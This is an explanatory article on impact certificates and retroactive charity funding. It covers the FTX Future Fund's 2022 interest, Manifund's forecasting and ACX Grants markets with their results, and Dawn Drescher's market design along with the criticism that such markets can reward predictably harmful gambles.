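# Impact certificates, the FTX Future Fund's 2022 project ideas, and the charity markets that followed

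## How impact certificates work, and what the Future Fund did with the idea

An impact certificate is a tradable claim to a share of the credit for a defined charitable project, and so to a share of any later reward for it. The project's founders sell some or all of the certificate to investors before the work starts. If the project goes well, a foundation or donor may buy the certificate from those investors. The arrangement borrows from venture capital, where early backers lose money on most companies and make it back on the few that succeed. Charity normally lacks buyers who reward early backers for a project's success, and impact certificates are an attempt to supply them.

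The Future Fund was one of the institutions that took an interest in the idea. The foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched it on 28 February 2022, and most of the foundation's money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder. *Announcing the Future Fund* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) set out a plan to give at least $100 million that year, and in principle up to $1 billion, to projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects, including work on the safe development of AI. The Fund also published a long list of projects it wanted someone to start. The Fund lasted less than nine months. FTX collapsed in November, and the Fund's staff resigned in an open letter on 10 November. According to *FTX's 'Effective Altruism' Future Fund Team Resigns* (2022), they expected there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor."

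### From issue to payout

A certificate that works as intended goes through five steps:

1. The founders issue it. The certificate states what the project is, who will do it and when, and it divides the credit into shares. A vague description puts buyers off, because they cannot tell whether the founders have already sold the same work under another name.
2. Investors buy shares, and the founders use the money to pay for the project. Founders can keep some of the shares for themselves.
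3. The founders carry out the work, or fail to.
4. A retro funder, meaning a foundation or donor that rewards finished projects, looks at the results and decides what they were worth. This is the project's ex post value. Its ex ante value is what it was worth in expectation before anyone began.
5. If the retro funder likes what it finds, it pays for the certificate, and the holders divide the money according to their shares. If no retro funder wants the certificate, the investors lose what they put in.

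The certificate gives its holder no claim on revenue, since most charitable projects have none. Its price depends entirely on what investors think a retro funder will pay later.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, discussed several design choices for impact certificates in *Impact Markets* in July 2022. In one version, a charity that needs $1 million to cure malaria in Senegal sells a single certificate for that sum, and a retro funder who later judges the project to be worth $5 million pays the holder that amount. This requires one buyer to put up the whole $1 million at the start, but dividing the certificate into shares, like company stock, lets many investors contribute. Alexander also considered a simpler scheme, which leaves out investors and pays directly for good work already done. This amounts to a prize, and it does not help a founder who has no money to begin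 with. Alexander thought it would at best encourage a few people to do cheap things that they might have done anyway.

### The investor's break-even condition

Let I be the sum invested, s the share of the certificate that it buys, p the chance that the project succeeds, and V the price that a retro funder pays for the whole certificate if it does. The investor receives s × V with probability p and nothing otherwise, so the expected payout is p × s × V. To break even on average, the investor needs

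p × s × V ≥ I.

If an investor pays $10,000 for half of a project with a one-in-four chance of success, the condition becomes 0.25 × 0.5 × V ≥ $10,000, so V must be at least $80,000. The sale values the whole certificate at $20,000, so the retro funder has to pay at least four times that. The multiple is always at least 1/p, so a project with a one-in-ten chance of success has to fetch at least ten times its starting valuation.

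Retro funders can set prices with the same arithmetic. *Retro funder profile and Manifund team recs, ACX Grants 2024*, a guide for investors in a later market, describes funders who start with the grant they would have made in advance and adjust it for the chance of success. By that rule, a funder who would have given $20,000 to an AI safety conference with a 50% chance of success should pay $40,000 after it succeeds.

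Paying for results does not automatically save the retro funder money. Suppose the $10,000 in the first example covers the project's entire budget. A conventional grantmaker who backs four such projects spends $40,000 and can expect one success. The retro funder pays $80,000 for the same success. Half goes to the investors, who only recover what they spent on all four projects, and half goes to the founders who kept their shares. If investors are good enough at choosing to find projects with a one-in-two chance at the same cost, the break-even price drops to $40,000. The retro funder then spends no more per success than the grantmaker, and does not have to evaluate the failures. The case for certificates therefore depends a good deal on whether investors know things about projects and founders that a foundation's staff do not, though a larger reward might also attract better founders.

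The formula also assumes that the retro funder is certain to pay. If the chance of payment is only one in two, the required price in the first example doubles to $160,000. Waiting raises the required price too. An investor who could have earned 10% a year elsewhere and waits two years needs $96,800 instead of $80,000. The risk that the buyer disappears is real, as the Future Fund's own grantees discovered.

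On the other hand, some investors will accept worse terms. In the 2024 market the proceeds had to stay in charity, so a purely commercial investor would have had no reason to take part. Someone who put $100 into a project that won a prize worth twice its original valuation could direct $200 to other charities or projects, but could not withdraw it. A person who was going to donate the $100 anyway gains even if they get back only half of it on average, because they can donate that half again.

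### Efforts under way before the Fund's list

The idea of impact certificates was more than seven years old when the Future Fund launched. *Crypto loves impact markets: notes from Schelling Point*, a report from a conference on paying for public goods, traces it to Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who later became prominent in AI alignment. The bibliography in *Papers, Articles, Presentations*, from Hypercerts, a project that makes digital records of charitable work, also starts with his November 2014 blog post, "Certificates of impact". Christiano proposed that people who do something good should issue a certificate for it and sell the certificate, so that the buyer takes over the credit. In 2015 he and the researcher Katja Grace tried this in a small program called The Impact Purchase.

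A second proposal came from cryptocurrency. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, and Optimism, a project that builds on Ethereum, published "Retroactive Public Goods Funding". It started from the premise that people agree more easily on what has been useful than on what will be, and proposed a standing body to reward public goods, such as free software, once their usefulness was clear. An impact market needs both something to sell, which was the focus of Christiano's proposal, and a buyer, which was the focus of this one.

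By then several people were working on such a market. Dawn Drescher and two collaborators say they spent June 2021 to March 2022 thinking almost exclusively about what could go wrong with one, which led to the article "Toward Impact Markets". The philosopher Owen Cotton-Barratt gave a talk on certificates and markets for them in November 2021. Alexander also had a plan, and said in July 2022 that it dated from the previous year.

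Two more efforts date from around February 2022, shortly before the list appeared. A small team built a first version of a certificate site at the hackathon of ETHDenver, an Ethereum conference, and planned to develop it into a serious market over the following months. Around the same time, an early cryptocurrency investor who funded AI alignment work announced a plan to sell impact. This donor had given about $40,000 in the past year and committed about $200,000 for the next two, typically in one-year grants of $14,000 to $20,000 to promising people who had no funding. Once a market existed, the donor would sell the impact of the grants that had turned out well and use the proceeds to make more grants. The donor announced this early to strengthen the link between a future buyer's payment and the donor's decisions at the time.

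None of these people needed the Future Fund's list to get started, but they may have had FTX's money in mind. The alignment donor mentioned that FTX was setting itself up as a major grantmaker, and anyone designing a market for retroactive funders has reason to notice when a very large funder is about to arrive.

### The list and the ideas competition

The list ranged from a new university to buying coal mines in order to close them. No copy of an entry on impact markets or retroactive funding has been found, so its wording, category and date of posting remain unknown. The date matters because the Fund planned to add ideas after the launch, and an entry added in April would be weak evidence of the Fund's thinking in February. The list stayed online to the end. An archived page of the Fund's website from 28 November 2022, which Longterm Wiki's *Announcing the Future Fund* reproduces, still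 has "Project Ideas" in its menu.

One surviving entry has a structure similar to an impact market. It proposed regular surveys asking whether policy decisions from ten, twenty or thirty years earlier had been mistakes, and subsidized prediction markets on the results of future surveys. People arguing about a policy today could cite the market's forecast of how it would later be judged. The Fund credited the idea to a comment by Christiano. As in an impact market, traders make money by predicting a later judgment, but their bets do not finance anything, and nobody pays the people who make good policy.

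The Fund also held a competition for new ideas, with a deadline of 7 March 2022 and a prize of $5,000 for each idea it liked enough to add to its list. It received close to 1,000 entries. Six won, and another fifteen received honorable mentions and $1,000 each but were not added to the list. One of those fifteen, "Retrospective grant evaluations", proposed paying evaluators to check which past grant decisions had held up over time, so that grantmakers would acquire a track record. The idea is easy to confuse with retroactive funding, but a successful project would only improve its funder's reputation. The project itself would receive no money, and there would be no certificate to trade.

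Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* that the competition and their other open calls for suggestions had given them less useful information than they had hoped.

### What the Fund paid for

The Fund's clearest link to impact certificates is its $1 million investment in Manifold Markets, a company whose website lets people bet play money on future events. Beckstead and colleagues listed the investment in the same update. They described it as support for building the platform, and added that Manifold was "also experimenting with impact certificates and charity prediction markets." The Fund was backing a company rather than buying certificates as a retro funder.

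The Fund's list accompanied its open call, which drew more than 1,700 applications, and the Fund financed 69 of them. The Manifold investment came through a separate regranting program, in which the Fund gave more than 100 chosen people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars and approved their recommendations by default, after screening for risks and conflicts of interest. The initiative therefore probably lay with one of these regrantors, so the investment is weak evidence that the list led to anything. By the end of June the Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, of which Manifold's share was under 1%.

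Regranting also had a retroactive element. The Fund paid regrantors for the volume and quality of their grants, and part of the payment depended on whether the Fund later supported the projects they had seeded. A regrantor who spotted a good project early would earn more if the Fund later supported it, which is similar to the incentive an impact market gives investors. However, regrantors were not risking their own money and had nothing to sell.

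Manifold's charity arm, Manifund, dates a $500,000 grant from the Fund to about April 2022. It is unclear whether this was a separate award or part of the $1 million, and the June update doesn't resolve this because it lists only some of the Fund's awards.

The Fund also contributed some legal work. A certificate bought in the hope of profit looks a lot like a security under US law, which broadly covers money put into a common enterprise in the expectation of profit from other people's efforts. According to Alexander's account in *Future Fund*, a wiki page that quotes from Astral Codex Ten, supporters of impact markets had tried for years to get a clear answer on this. In 2022 the Fund got opinions from lawyers, who considered the markets definitely legal as long as only accredited investors took part, meaning people whom US rules class as wealthy or expert enough to buy unregistered securities.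 Alexander added a caveat about who those lawyers worked for. Limiting the markets to accredited investors is also restrictive for a mechanism that is supposed to draw on the knowledge of many small investors.

Manifold still had some of the Fund's money after the bankruptcy. When Alexander announced a round of small forecasting grants that would use certificates in 2023, he explained that Manifold had spent part of the money on its charity program and on developing its platform. The rest was in an account "pending final disposition." None of the retro funders' money for rewarding projects in that round came from a source connected to FTX.

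## Manifund's impact markets, 2022 to 2026

Manifund started in 2022 as the charity arm of Manifold, a prediction market company that the Future Fund had invested in. At first it only let Manifold's traders donate their winnings. That changed when Scott Alexander went looking for a new way to run ACX Grants, his blog's grants program. He had run one conventional round, and Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold, suspected that he hated picking the winners himself. In an impact market, investors would do much of the picking. Chen and Rachel Weinberg built the first version of a site in less than two weeks, explicitly aiming to "make impact markets happen." Alexander wanted a cheap trial before using it for a whole grants round.

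### What Alexander had to decide

Alexander could not find a good way to set the opening price of a project's shares. In *Impact Markets* he imagined a project that costs $1 million and that everyone expects to be worth $5 million. If the founders sell shares at cost, the fastest buyers take them all and can immediately resell them for nearly five times as much, without having contributed any judgment. An auction would give that gain to the founders, who might then get rich from charity.

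He also sketched an auction in which the funding stays fixed at $1 million and investors compete to accept the smallest share of the certificate. If the winner accepts 21% and a retro funder later values the project at $5 million, the winner receives $1.05 million. The founders keep the other 79% as a mark of credit, which retro funders agree never to buy. Alexander called this a hack, because founders would have little reason to bargain hard for shares they could not sell.

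A charity that doesn't sell all its shares may raise too little to carry out its plan. For example, if it needs $500,000 to build a medicine factory and another $500,000 to make the medicine, it can do nothing with $400,000. Alexander's preferred solution was an assurance contract, as used by Kickstarter, in which investors promise to buy shares and pay only if the promises add up to the full amount. If the charity wants to expand later, it sells a separate certificate for the expansion. Otherwise, the people who backed a good $1 million plan could lose half their money because others put $9 million into a bad expansion.

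Alexander's lawyer told him that investors would never be able to deduct the cost of a certificate. This is a serious disadvantage compared with donating, since a donor with a 50% marginal tax rate can give a charity $2 for every $1 of after-tax cost. For the first trial, Alexander guessed that founders would owe income tax on the money they raised and investors would owe capital gains tax on any profit.

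Alexander was "extremely split" on whether founders should profit. The prospect of wealth might draw talented people into charity, but it would also raise the price of work people already do. One of his reviewers gave the example of an AI safety researcher whose work large foundations might value at $10 million a year, but who earned an ordinary six-figure engineer's salary. If a market paid for this researcher's impact, funders could spend more than ten times as much on the same research.

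### The forecasting mini-grants

The trial opened in February 2023 and was limited to forecasting projects, which Alexander felt qualified to judge. Astral Codex Ten's *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants* gives the rules. Founders could ask for between $250 and $20,000, and accredited investors bid for shares by auction. Both founders and investors could keep any profit in cash. Founders had until 1 September to work on their projects. Alexander would then spend $20,000, or three times the total investment if that was less, and divide it among the projects in proportion to their value. The post warned that investors would lose money on average if they put in more than $20,000 in total.

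Investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. By then Alexander had widened his budget to between $20,000 and $40,000, and he decided to pay the median of five judges' valuations for each project. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results*, the medians totaled $21,125, and only one project was profitable for its investors. Alexander and Chen then raised their offers for two others that they especially liked, which brought the total to $31,125 and the number of profitable projects to three.

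| Project | Investors paid | Investors were due |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality workshops at the University of Maryland | $300 | $7,500 |
| OPTIC, a student forecasting tournament (largest investor only) | $3,306 | $6,072 |
| Manifolio, a tool for sizing bets on Manifold | $4,000 | $6,900 |
| A study of forecasts of long-term effects | $3,000 | $2,000 |

The first three projects account for about $25,900 of the total. The founders of OPTIC and Manifolio kept shares worth $4,324, so investors as a group recovered at most about $26,800, or 81% of what they put in.

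Founders' own pricing produced some of the oddest results. Max Morawski, who ran the Maryland workshops, expected about ten students and got sixty. He had sold the entire certificate for $300, so his investor received the whole gain, and Alexander invited him to claim some of his other expenses. The founder of the Base Rate Times, a news-style display of prediction markets, overpriced his project. He valued it at $20,000 and found no investors, but built it anyway. The judges valued it at $6,000, but it was not eligible for a payout because it had raised no money in the market. Chen later regretted that rule.

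The judges were also supposed to consider what unfinished projects might become, which caused trouble when they valued Devansh Mehta's project, an impact market for investigative journalism in India. Four judges recommended relatively low sums. The fifth, Marcus Abramovitch, recommended $50,000, more than twice what the others had assigned to all 18 projects combined. The median recommendation was $1,000. Alexander felt that the market had failed Mehta, because it was meant to spare funders from guessing about the future and they had just had to guess. He let Mehta and the main investor choose between $1,000 now and a later valuation of the finished project, which could pay them between $0 and $10,000. Using the median also put Mehta at a disadvantage he would not have had in an open market, where one enthusiastic buyer is enough.

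Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10. The market had run without a disaster, but he and Chen disagreed with many of the investors' choices, which he called "pretty damning" for a system meant to anticipate the funders' judgment. The judges saw little need for the best-funded project, an $8,000 subsidy for betting on the Polymarket exchange. Chen replied in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that a relative of the founder had supplied $7,400 of the money, so the project's funding is poor evidence about outside investors. Chen gave the trial 6. One investor, whose $2,000 had shrunk to $1,489, gave it 9, arguing that the funders had paid only for results and taken none of the risk.

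Another reader suggested that funders publish a short first impression of every project, which might have saved the $8,000. Alexander answered that in a round with 500 applicants, this would take longer than judging them the usual way. He hoped for a market with many buyers, where investors could learn each buyer's tastes from that buyer's past grants.

Manifund first tried certificates for writing about AI in the same months. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, was offering $225,000 in prizes for essays on AI, and Manifund invited entrants to sell part of their possible winnings. An author who saw a one-in-ten chance at a $50,000 prize could sell that chance for $7,500 to someone who put it at one in five. Only five essays were included, and none won. In its review of 2023, Manifund scored the experiment 2 out of 10 and questioned whether certificates suit essays, since the investment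 arrives after the work is done.

### The ACX Grants 2024 market

Alexander combined the two methods in the next full round of ACX Grants. He funded 33 projects directly for $1.35 million, and applicants he turned down could offer certificates on Manifund instead. He steered AI safety proposals toward the market from the start because he found such work hard to judge and often had conflicts of interest, as he explained in the call for applications reproduced on the wiki page *Manifund*. The organizers also planned to screen out projects that might do severe harm.

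About 140 applicants qualified for the market and expressed interest, but only 44 had completed the paperwork when it opened in March 2024. The number later passed 50. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that anyone could invest this time, accredited or not. The returns had to stay in charity because a stock market open to the public would have needed US regulatory approvals that the organizers were not equipped to get.

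Five retro funders signed up. Two, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, regularly pay for AI safety work. The others were the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, the Animal Welfare Fund and the following round of ACX Grants. Manifund estimated that the five together gave away $5–33 million a year, but certificates would have to compete with new proposals for a part of that money. Manifund said on its page for the round only that funders had "expressed interest" in awarding prizes.

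Investors were slow to appear. Halfway through, Manifund recruited 24 volunteers and gave each of them $500 to invest. The donor Anton Makiievskyi provided all of this money and added $5,000 for one volunteer whose comments had impressed him. The volunteers helped place about $17,000. By the end, 12 projects had reached their minimum and raised about $50,000 in total, at a combined valuation of about $200,000, according to Manifund's review of early 2024. If that total includes the volunteers' money, as it appears to, about a third of it was invested by people who weren't risking their own money.

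One of the 12 was clearly an AI safety project, the first year of a group called AI Safety Tokyo. It reached its minimum funding, according to a prediction market on the round, *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding*, on Manifold. Two others had some connection to the field. Alex Khurgin was raising money for three videos, one on AI risk. Aditya Arpitha Prasad wanted to hand out copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* in Bangalore because many alignment researchers trace their interest in the field to it.

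The retro funders were due to judge the projects in early 2025, but no public record shows that any of them bought a certificate. In October 2025, Alexander announced the next round's 42 grants in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). He wrote that he hadn't "gotten to the impact certificates yet" and would announce those later. He may since have settled them privately, but the investors' returns, the main result of the experiment, remain unknown.

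### Who captures the surplus?

A reader named Zach raised the most serious objection to the 2024 design in the comments on Manifund's announcement. Suppose Alice needs $1 for a project that is certain to be worth $10 to a funder. With an ordinary grant, the funder pays $1 and comes out $9 ahead. In an impact market, the first investor to understand the project pays the $1, then sells the certificate to the funder for $10, which leaves the funder with no surplus. If Alice keeps most of the shares, most of the gain goes to her, but the funder still pays $10. She could even write a weak application on purpose, so that nobody funds her in advance, and put up the $1 herself.

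Weinberg replied that retro funders were supposed to pay the grant they would have made in advance, divided by the chance of success, rather than the full value of a success. Alice's project would have received a $1 grant and was certain to succeed, so its certificate would sell for $1. Under this rule, the funder spends no more on average than it would have on grants, and keeps its surplus.

Zach then described a project for which the rule gives no sensible price. Bob needs $10, and the funder sees a 1% chance of a result worth $100. The expected value is only $1, so the funder would have refused, and there is no grant to adjust. Dividing Bob's costs by 1% gives $1,000, ten times what success is worth. Weinberg thought the funder should pay $100, because it would pay nothing for the 99 similar projects that fail. An investor who sees better than a one-in-ten chance would then expect to profit,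 but the funder would only break even by its own estimate. Impact markets are meant to fund projects like Bob's, which an investor believes in and a foundation does not. Manifund left such cases to each funder, and Zach worried that investors would expect one pricing method and get a less generous one.

One of the volunteer investors gave a different answer. Alexander had gone through the applications first and could have funded any obvious bargain himself. Investors could profit from the rest only by predicting his later judgment better than he had, and in that case they had earned their money. Alexander had similarly argued in *Impact Markets* that if an investor picks winners twice as often as a foundation does, a range of prices leaves both better off.

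This defense is weaker for AI safety. Alexander wrote in *ACX Grants Results 2024* that he passed over several alignment proposals because he could not fully evaluate them, so he may well have left some bargains for investors.

The 2023 trial had produced a case much like Alice's. Alexander paid $7,500 for the Maryland workshops, which he could have funded with a $300 grant. But across the round, investors spent more than he did, so in effect they subsidized him. Judging by the 2024 prices, founders seemed to have more to gain than investors. Investors had bought only about a quarter of the certificates by value. For them to break even as a group, the retro funders would have to pay roughly $200,000 for projects that had raised $50,000. About $150,000 of that would go to the founders for the shares they had kept.

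### The turn to regranting

Certificates were a small part of Manifund's work even before the 2024 market opened. In 2023 it sent projects $2.012 million as ordinary grants and $45,000 through certificates, about 2% of the total. Technical AI safety received $1.57 million that year and AI governance received $112,000. Nearly all of this must have come from grants, since certificates provided so little money and most of that went to forecasting.

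After investors had funded the mini-grants, Manifund had almost nothing to do for six months while the founders worked, so it had time for another program. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had just left the Future Fund, asked whether Manifund would organize regranting on the Fund's model. He considered regranting the best thing the Fund had invented, and Chen agreed. In May 2023 Aschenbrenner put Manifund in touch with an anonymous donor willing to spend about $1.5 million. Manifund already had a website, legal entity and payment system from the mini-grants.

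Five regrantors received budgets of up to about $400,000 each, and Manifund added eleven more with smaller budgets at its own expense. One of the five, Aschenbrenner, gave $200,000 for computing power to alignment researchers mentored by Ethan Perez, a few days after Perez asked him for help, and another $200,000 two months later. That one grant was almost nine times as large as all the money that passed through certificates that year. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, made nine grants, including one of $100,000 to a team whose leader he had once mentored.

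Regranting drew on the same kind of private knowledge that certificates were supposed to reward, and it was much easier to arrange. A regranting program needs a donor and some people with good judgment. Manifund described certificates as a three-sided market that needs founders, investors and a retro funder at the same time. It found the retro funder hardest to recruit, because most donors don't think of paying for work already done. But some large regrantors were too busy to look for projects and spent much of their money in the last weeks of the year, and Manifund had to turn down two grants that it would otherwise have approved.

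Two more certificate rounds ended in early 2024. The Manifold Community Fund paid $16,000 to 12 projects, but the best project had raised nothing from investors, and Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked as well. An essay contest with the newsletter ChinaTalk attracted no investors at all. Manifund said it had still not found a case in which certificates led to better funding decisions. It then renewed its AI safety regranting with about $1.6 million for six regrantors, including Aschenbrenner and Hubinger.

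### Chen's verdict in 2026

In 2026 Chen offered to lead a session called "What's next for impact markets?" at a conference on the future after advanced AI, but nobody signed up. Christiano and Alexander were among the conference's speakers.

Chen then published a retrospective conceding that Manifund's original plan, to prove the idea with small trials and then expand, had failed. A small trial needs nearly as much explanation and administration as a large one, and it needs investors who will study a project closely for a few hundred dollars. Few people have that skill. Chen thought that language models might reduce the problem by making unusual assets easier to price.

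He also doubted that charities need a special instrument. A founder could set up an ordinary company, or a public benefit corporation, whose charter states a social purpose. A small fund such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund could buy shares at the start. If the work went well, a large foundation could award the company a prize, buy its services, or invest at a higher valuation and let the early backers sell. Company law already settles who owns what and how founders get paid, questions that had taken up much of Alexander's 2022 post.

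Alexander had made the case against giving charitable money to companies in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds*. Companies can already go to venture capitalists, and if those experts decline, a charitable funder should wonder why. That argument is weaker for a company whose main product is AI safety, since its value to the public may never show up as profit. But such a company's shares are worth little unless a foundation eventually pays for the results. Incorporation settles the legal form but doesn't fix the shortage of retro funders. It also doesn't help existing nonprofits, and Chen pointed out that much of the best AI safety work happens inside them.

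Chen still considers impact markets the best of the known ways to coordinate philanthropy at scale. Markets direct trillions of dollars in the technology industry, and he expects the new wealth from AI to bring more money into AI safety than a few foundations can allocate well. Manifund next plans to run demonstrations with pretend dollars and publish its estimates of what different funders have achieved. It hopes donors will come to trust its valuations enough to commit real money based on them.

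## Dawn Drescher's Impact Markets and the danger of rewarding harmful gambles

Dawn Drescher began with the rules for a market, whereas Manifund built a site first and adjusted its rules as it went. Drescher had run two small charities and worked for what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group focused on preventing extreme suffering. In 2022 she and three collaborators published "Toward Impact Markets", a long plan for a market with defenses against fraud, extortion and reckless projects. Their work had begun before the Future Fund existed, and one of the Fund's regrantors later supported it.

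### The market on paper

The plan treats an impact market as a prize contest in which contestants can raise money before they compete. The buyers are prize committees, ideally at foundations with experienced grantmakers. Drescher's team thought the committees could rarely specify good results in advance, so investors would have to work out what a committee would reward by reading what it wrote and talking to its members.

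Anyone who wants part of the prize signs a contract that states who owns which share of the credit. A research paper makes a good certificate because it has named authors and either appears or doesn't. Leaflets are a poor choice because the credit for their effects is hard to divide. Suppose Eve hands out 1,000 vegan leaflets at a London station and sells 90% of the credit. Some readers change their diets, start leafleting themselves, and sell the credit for that, so Eve's buyers can no longer tell how much of the result belongs to them.

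Someone could also sell the same work twice under different descriptions, such as "a fundraiser for Rethink Priorities" and "a fundraiser at a vertical farming expo". The plan relies on auditors to catch this. They would check each certificate before its sale and publish their findings in a common format, so that other auditors could search for overlaps. The team expected this to catch obvious duplicates but miss subtle ones.

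For trading, the team designed an auction in which the holder must sell to anyone who bids enough above the last price, for example 10% more. The founders receive a small percentage of each seller's profit, so they earn something from later trades even if they have sold all their shares. However, the price can only go up, so it can't reflect bad news about the project.

The team also planned for a shortage of retro funders. Investors would pay into a common pot, each backing a particular certificate, and a jury would use the pot to buy the certificates of successful projects. In the team's example, a $1 million distribution of malaria nets adds about $174,000 to the pot and later receives about $1.86 million from it. The difference has to come from people who backed other projects, or from donors. The team admitted that it took a while to find numbers that gave investors a profit.

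### Testing the efficiency claim

"Toward Impact Markets" suggested that certificates could make funders who expect most of their grants to fail and a few to succeed spectacularly ten to a hundred times as efficient. Its example is a funder of conferences that spends a day assessing each proposal and sees one in five succeed. The estimate included a saving of five to ten times from not carrying the risk of failure. But that saving disappears once the funder compensates investors for carrying that risk. If the funder waits and pays five times the cost of each success, it spends as much as it would have by funding all five conferences.

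One of the three possible gains that remain is evaluation time, since the funder doesn't have to assess the four failures. The plan estimated that this would halve the time spent on evaluation. The saving matters more when grants are small. If each conference costs $20,000 and each assessment takes a day of staff time at $500, assessing five conferences adds $2,500 to $100,000 in grants. For five $2,000 projects, the assessments add $2,500 to $10,000 in grants and make up a fifth of the total cost.

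The funder can also keep its money invested for longer, which the plan valued at about 10% a year over a year or two. But investors give up the same return while they wait, so they will want a price high enough to make up for it.

The third gain comes from investors who choose better than the funder. In a later article, Drescher imagined a funder who succeeds with one project in ten and spends as much reviewing each project as funding it. Each success then costs the funder 20 units, ten for grants and ten for reviews. An investor with the same costs per project who picks successful projects twice as often spends ten units per success, half as much, which leaves ten for the two to divide. If the investor chooses no better and reviews no more cheaply, there is nothing to divide.

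The article also overstated how long such an investor could wait. It gave eight to nine years for someone who could earn 30% a year elsewhere, because it compared the profit on one success with the cost of a single project. With the four failures included, the investor only doubles their money and should wait no more than about two and a half years.

The team's boldest figure came from a separate model. As Drescher (2023) reported in *A Fresh FAQ on GiveWiki and Impact Markets Generally*, it found that impact markets were unlikely to improve on current funding by less than 60 times or more than 11,000 times. The model multiplies six guesses:

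| Source of improvement | Assumed factor |
|---|---|
| More seed funding, partly from overoptimistic investors | 1–20 |
| Investors who speak other languages | 1–3 |
| Investors in other social circles | 1–10 |
| Shared costs, such as one server for many projects | 1–10 |
| More talent, attracted by shares in the certificates | 1–5 |
| Better research by funders with more free time | 1–10 |

None of the ranges goes below one, so the model cannot produce a result in which a market makes things worse. The first factor is also partly a transfer from investors who lose money. Drescher cited evidence that contests can attract up to 50 times the prize money in investment, but in Manifund's 2023 trial investors put in only about 7% more than the funders paid out. She warned that multiplying so many factors easily produces big numbers, and called this the main reason the team didn't "greatly trust"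 the result. She thought the range was probably too high.

Her narrower argument, that impact markets are best suited to small, speculative projects, is more convincing. If a funder thinks a project has a 99% chance of success and an investor thinks it has a 99.5% chance, the investor can make only about half a percent. If the founder is unknown, the funder may see a 10% chance and a friend of the founder 20%, so the friend can double their money.

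### Why a harmful project can attract investors

Those are also the projects about which the most serious objection arises. Imagine a project with even odds of doing 100 units of good or 200 units of harm. Its expected value is

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−200) = −50,

so nobody should start it. Now suppose that a retro funder pays $1 for each unit of good. If the project succeeds, the certificate is worth $100. If it does harm, the certificate is worth nothing, since no one can make its owner pay for the damage. The owner expects

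0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50.

An investor could pay up to $50 for the certificate while agreeing that the project is a bad idea. The price would be the same if the harm were 200,000 units instead of 200.

Owen Cotton-Barratt and a co-author who posts as Ofer set out this argument in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022). They thought Ryan Carey had probably noticed the problem first. Drescher also knew about it and had named it "distribution mismatch". Cotton-Barratt had worked with her on rules for certificates and was not hostile to impact markets.

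An ordinary charity can also find a single funder for a project that everyone else considers harmful, but that funder at least has to believe the project is good. An investor in certificates only has to believe it might turn out well, so a certificate market rewards projects for having unpredictable results.

One commenter compared this to limited liability, which lets shareholders keep a company's gains without bearing its worst losses. "Toward Impact Markets" had already considered the parallel with business. Governments tax or restrict some of the harm that companies do, and if one company doesn't cause that harm, a competitor often will. Charities have fewer competitors, so the harm they cause is less likely to have happened anyway.

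AI safety is especially exposed to this danger. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt mentioned projects that might publicize dangerous information, run hazardous machine learning experiments, speed up AI development or intensify competition between AI companies. A selfish investor would lose nothing extra from the worst outcome, human extinction, because money would then be useless. Funders also cannot easily tell afterwards which projects did harm. Ofer cited the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic as events that nobody can reliably judge as good or bad.

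The two critics thought the people building the markets faced the same incentive, because they might one day sell certificates for having built them but would owe nothing if the markets did harm. The critics wanted this work to be funded only in advance, and they wanted no market to launch without rough agreement within the effective altruism movement, which most of these funders and founders came from.

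Drescher's team had already launched an impact market, with a prize round for articles on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The team replied that prize contests had long existed without routinely causing catastrophes, and that anyone with money and a Twitter following could already offer rewards for dangerous work. It controlled its own site, could delete any certificate or shut the site down, and offered both critics a place on a committee to screen projects. It had accepted some entries about impact markets, but was willing to exclude them in future. These safeguards were sensible for a small site run by cautious people, but later markets would not have to adopt them.

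### Paying the lower of two values

The plan's main defense is a rule that retro funders should value a project at the lower of its ex ante and ex post value. For the gamble above, these are −50 and +100, so the funder pays nothing even if the project succeeds. Investors who expect this will stay away. Drescher compared the project to treating a mild headache with a drug that is 99% likely to kill the patient. Even if the patient recovers, the doctor has acted badly.

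The rule is hard for a retro funder to follow. The funder must first estimate honestly how a project looked before it began, and people who know that a gamble paid off tend to underrate how risky it was. The economist Phil Trammell proposed opening a prediction market when founders register a certificate, so that funders can later check what traders expected at the time. With or without such a market, funders have to do some of the forecasting that retroactive funding was supposed to spare them, though only for projects that have succeeded.

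All the other buyers have to follow the rule too. A certificate's price depends on the most generous future buyer, and careful funders cannot cancel out a careless one by declining to buy. Suppose investors in the gamble see a 20% chance that someone will later ignore the rule and pay the full $100. They can still expect

0.5 × 0.2 × $100 = $10,

which is enough to finance a cheap but harmful project. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt expected some funders to prefer something simpler, such as buying whatever impact they like.

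If funders used the rule to set prices, it would also discourage the long shots that impact markets are meant to support. Take a harmless project with a one-in-ten chance of producing $100 of value. Its ex ante value is $10, so the funder pays $10 if it succeeds. An investor has only a one-in-ten chance of receiving that, and will therefore pay at most $1 for a project worth $10. Funders can avoid this by using ex ante value only to exclude projects that were harmful in expectation, and paying for the others according to their results.

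Commenters suggested making owners share the losses. If the owner of the gamble had to deposit more than $100 and forfeit it when the project did harm, the investment would no longer be profitable, and a $200 deposit would match the full damage. Others proposed compulsory insurance, with insurers judging the risk. Both ideas need a trusted body to decide what counts as harm, and no deposit or insurance policy could cover a catastrophe that threatens civilization. Betting against bad certificates wouldn't help either. As Ofer pointed out, a certificate with a 10% chance of fetching $1 million is worth $100,000, however harmful the project, so anyone betting that it is worth less would lose money on average.

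### From certificates to GiveWiki

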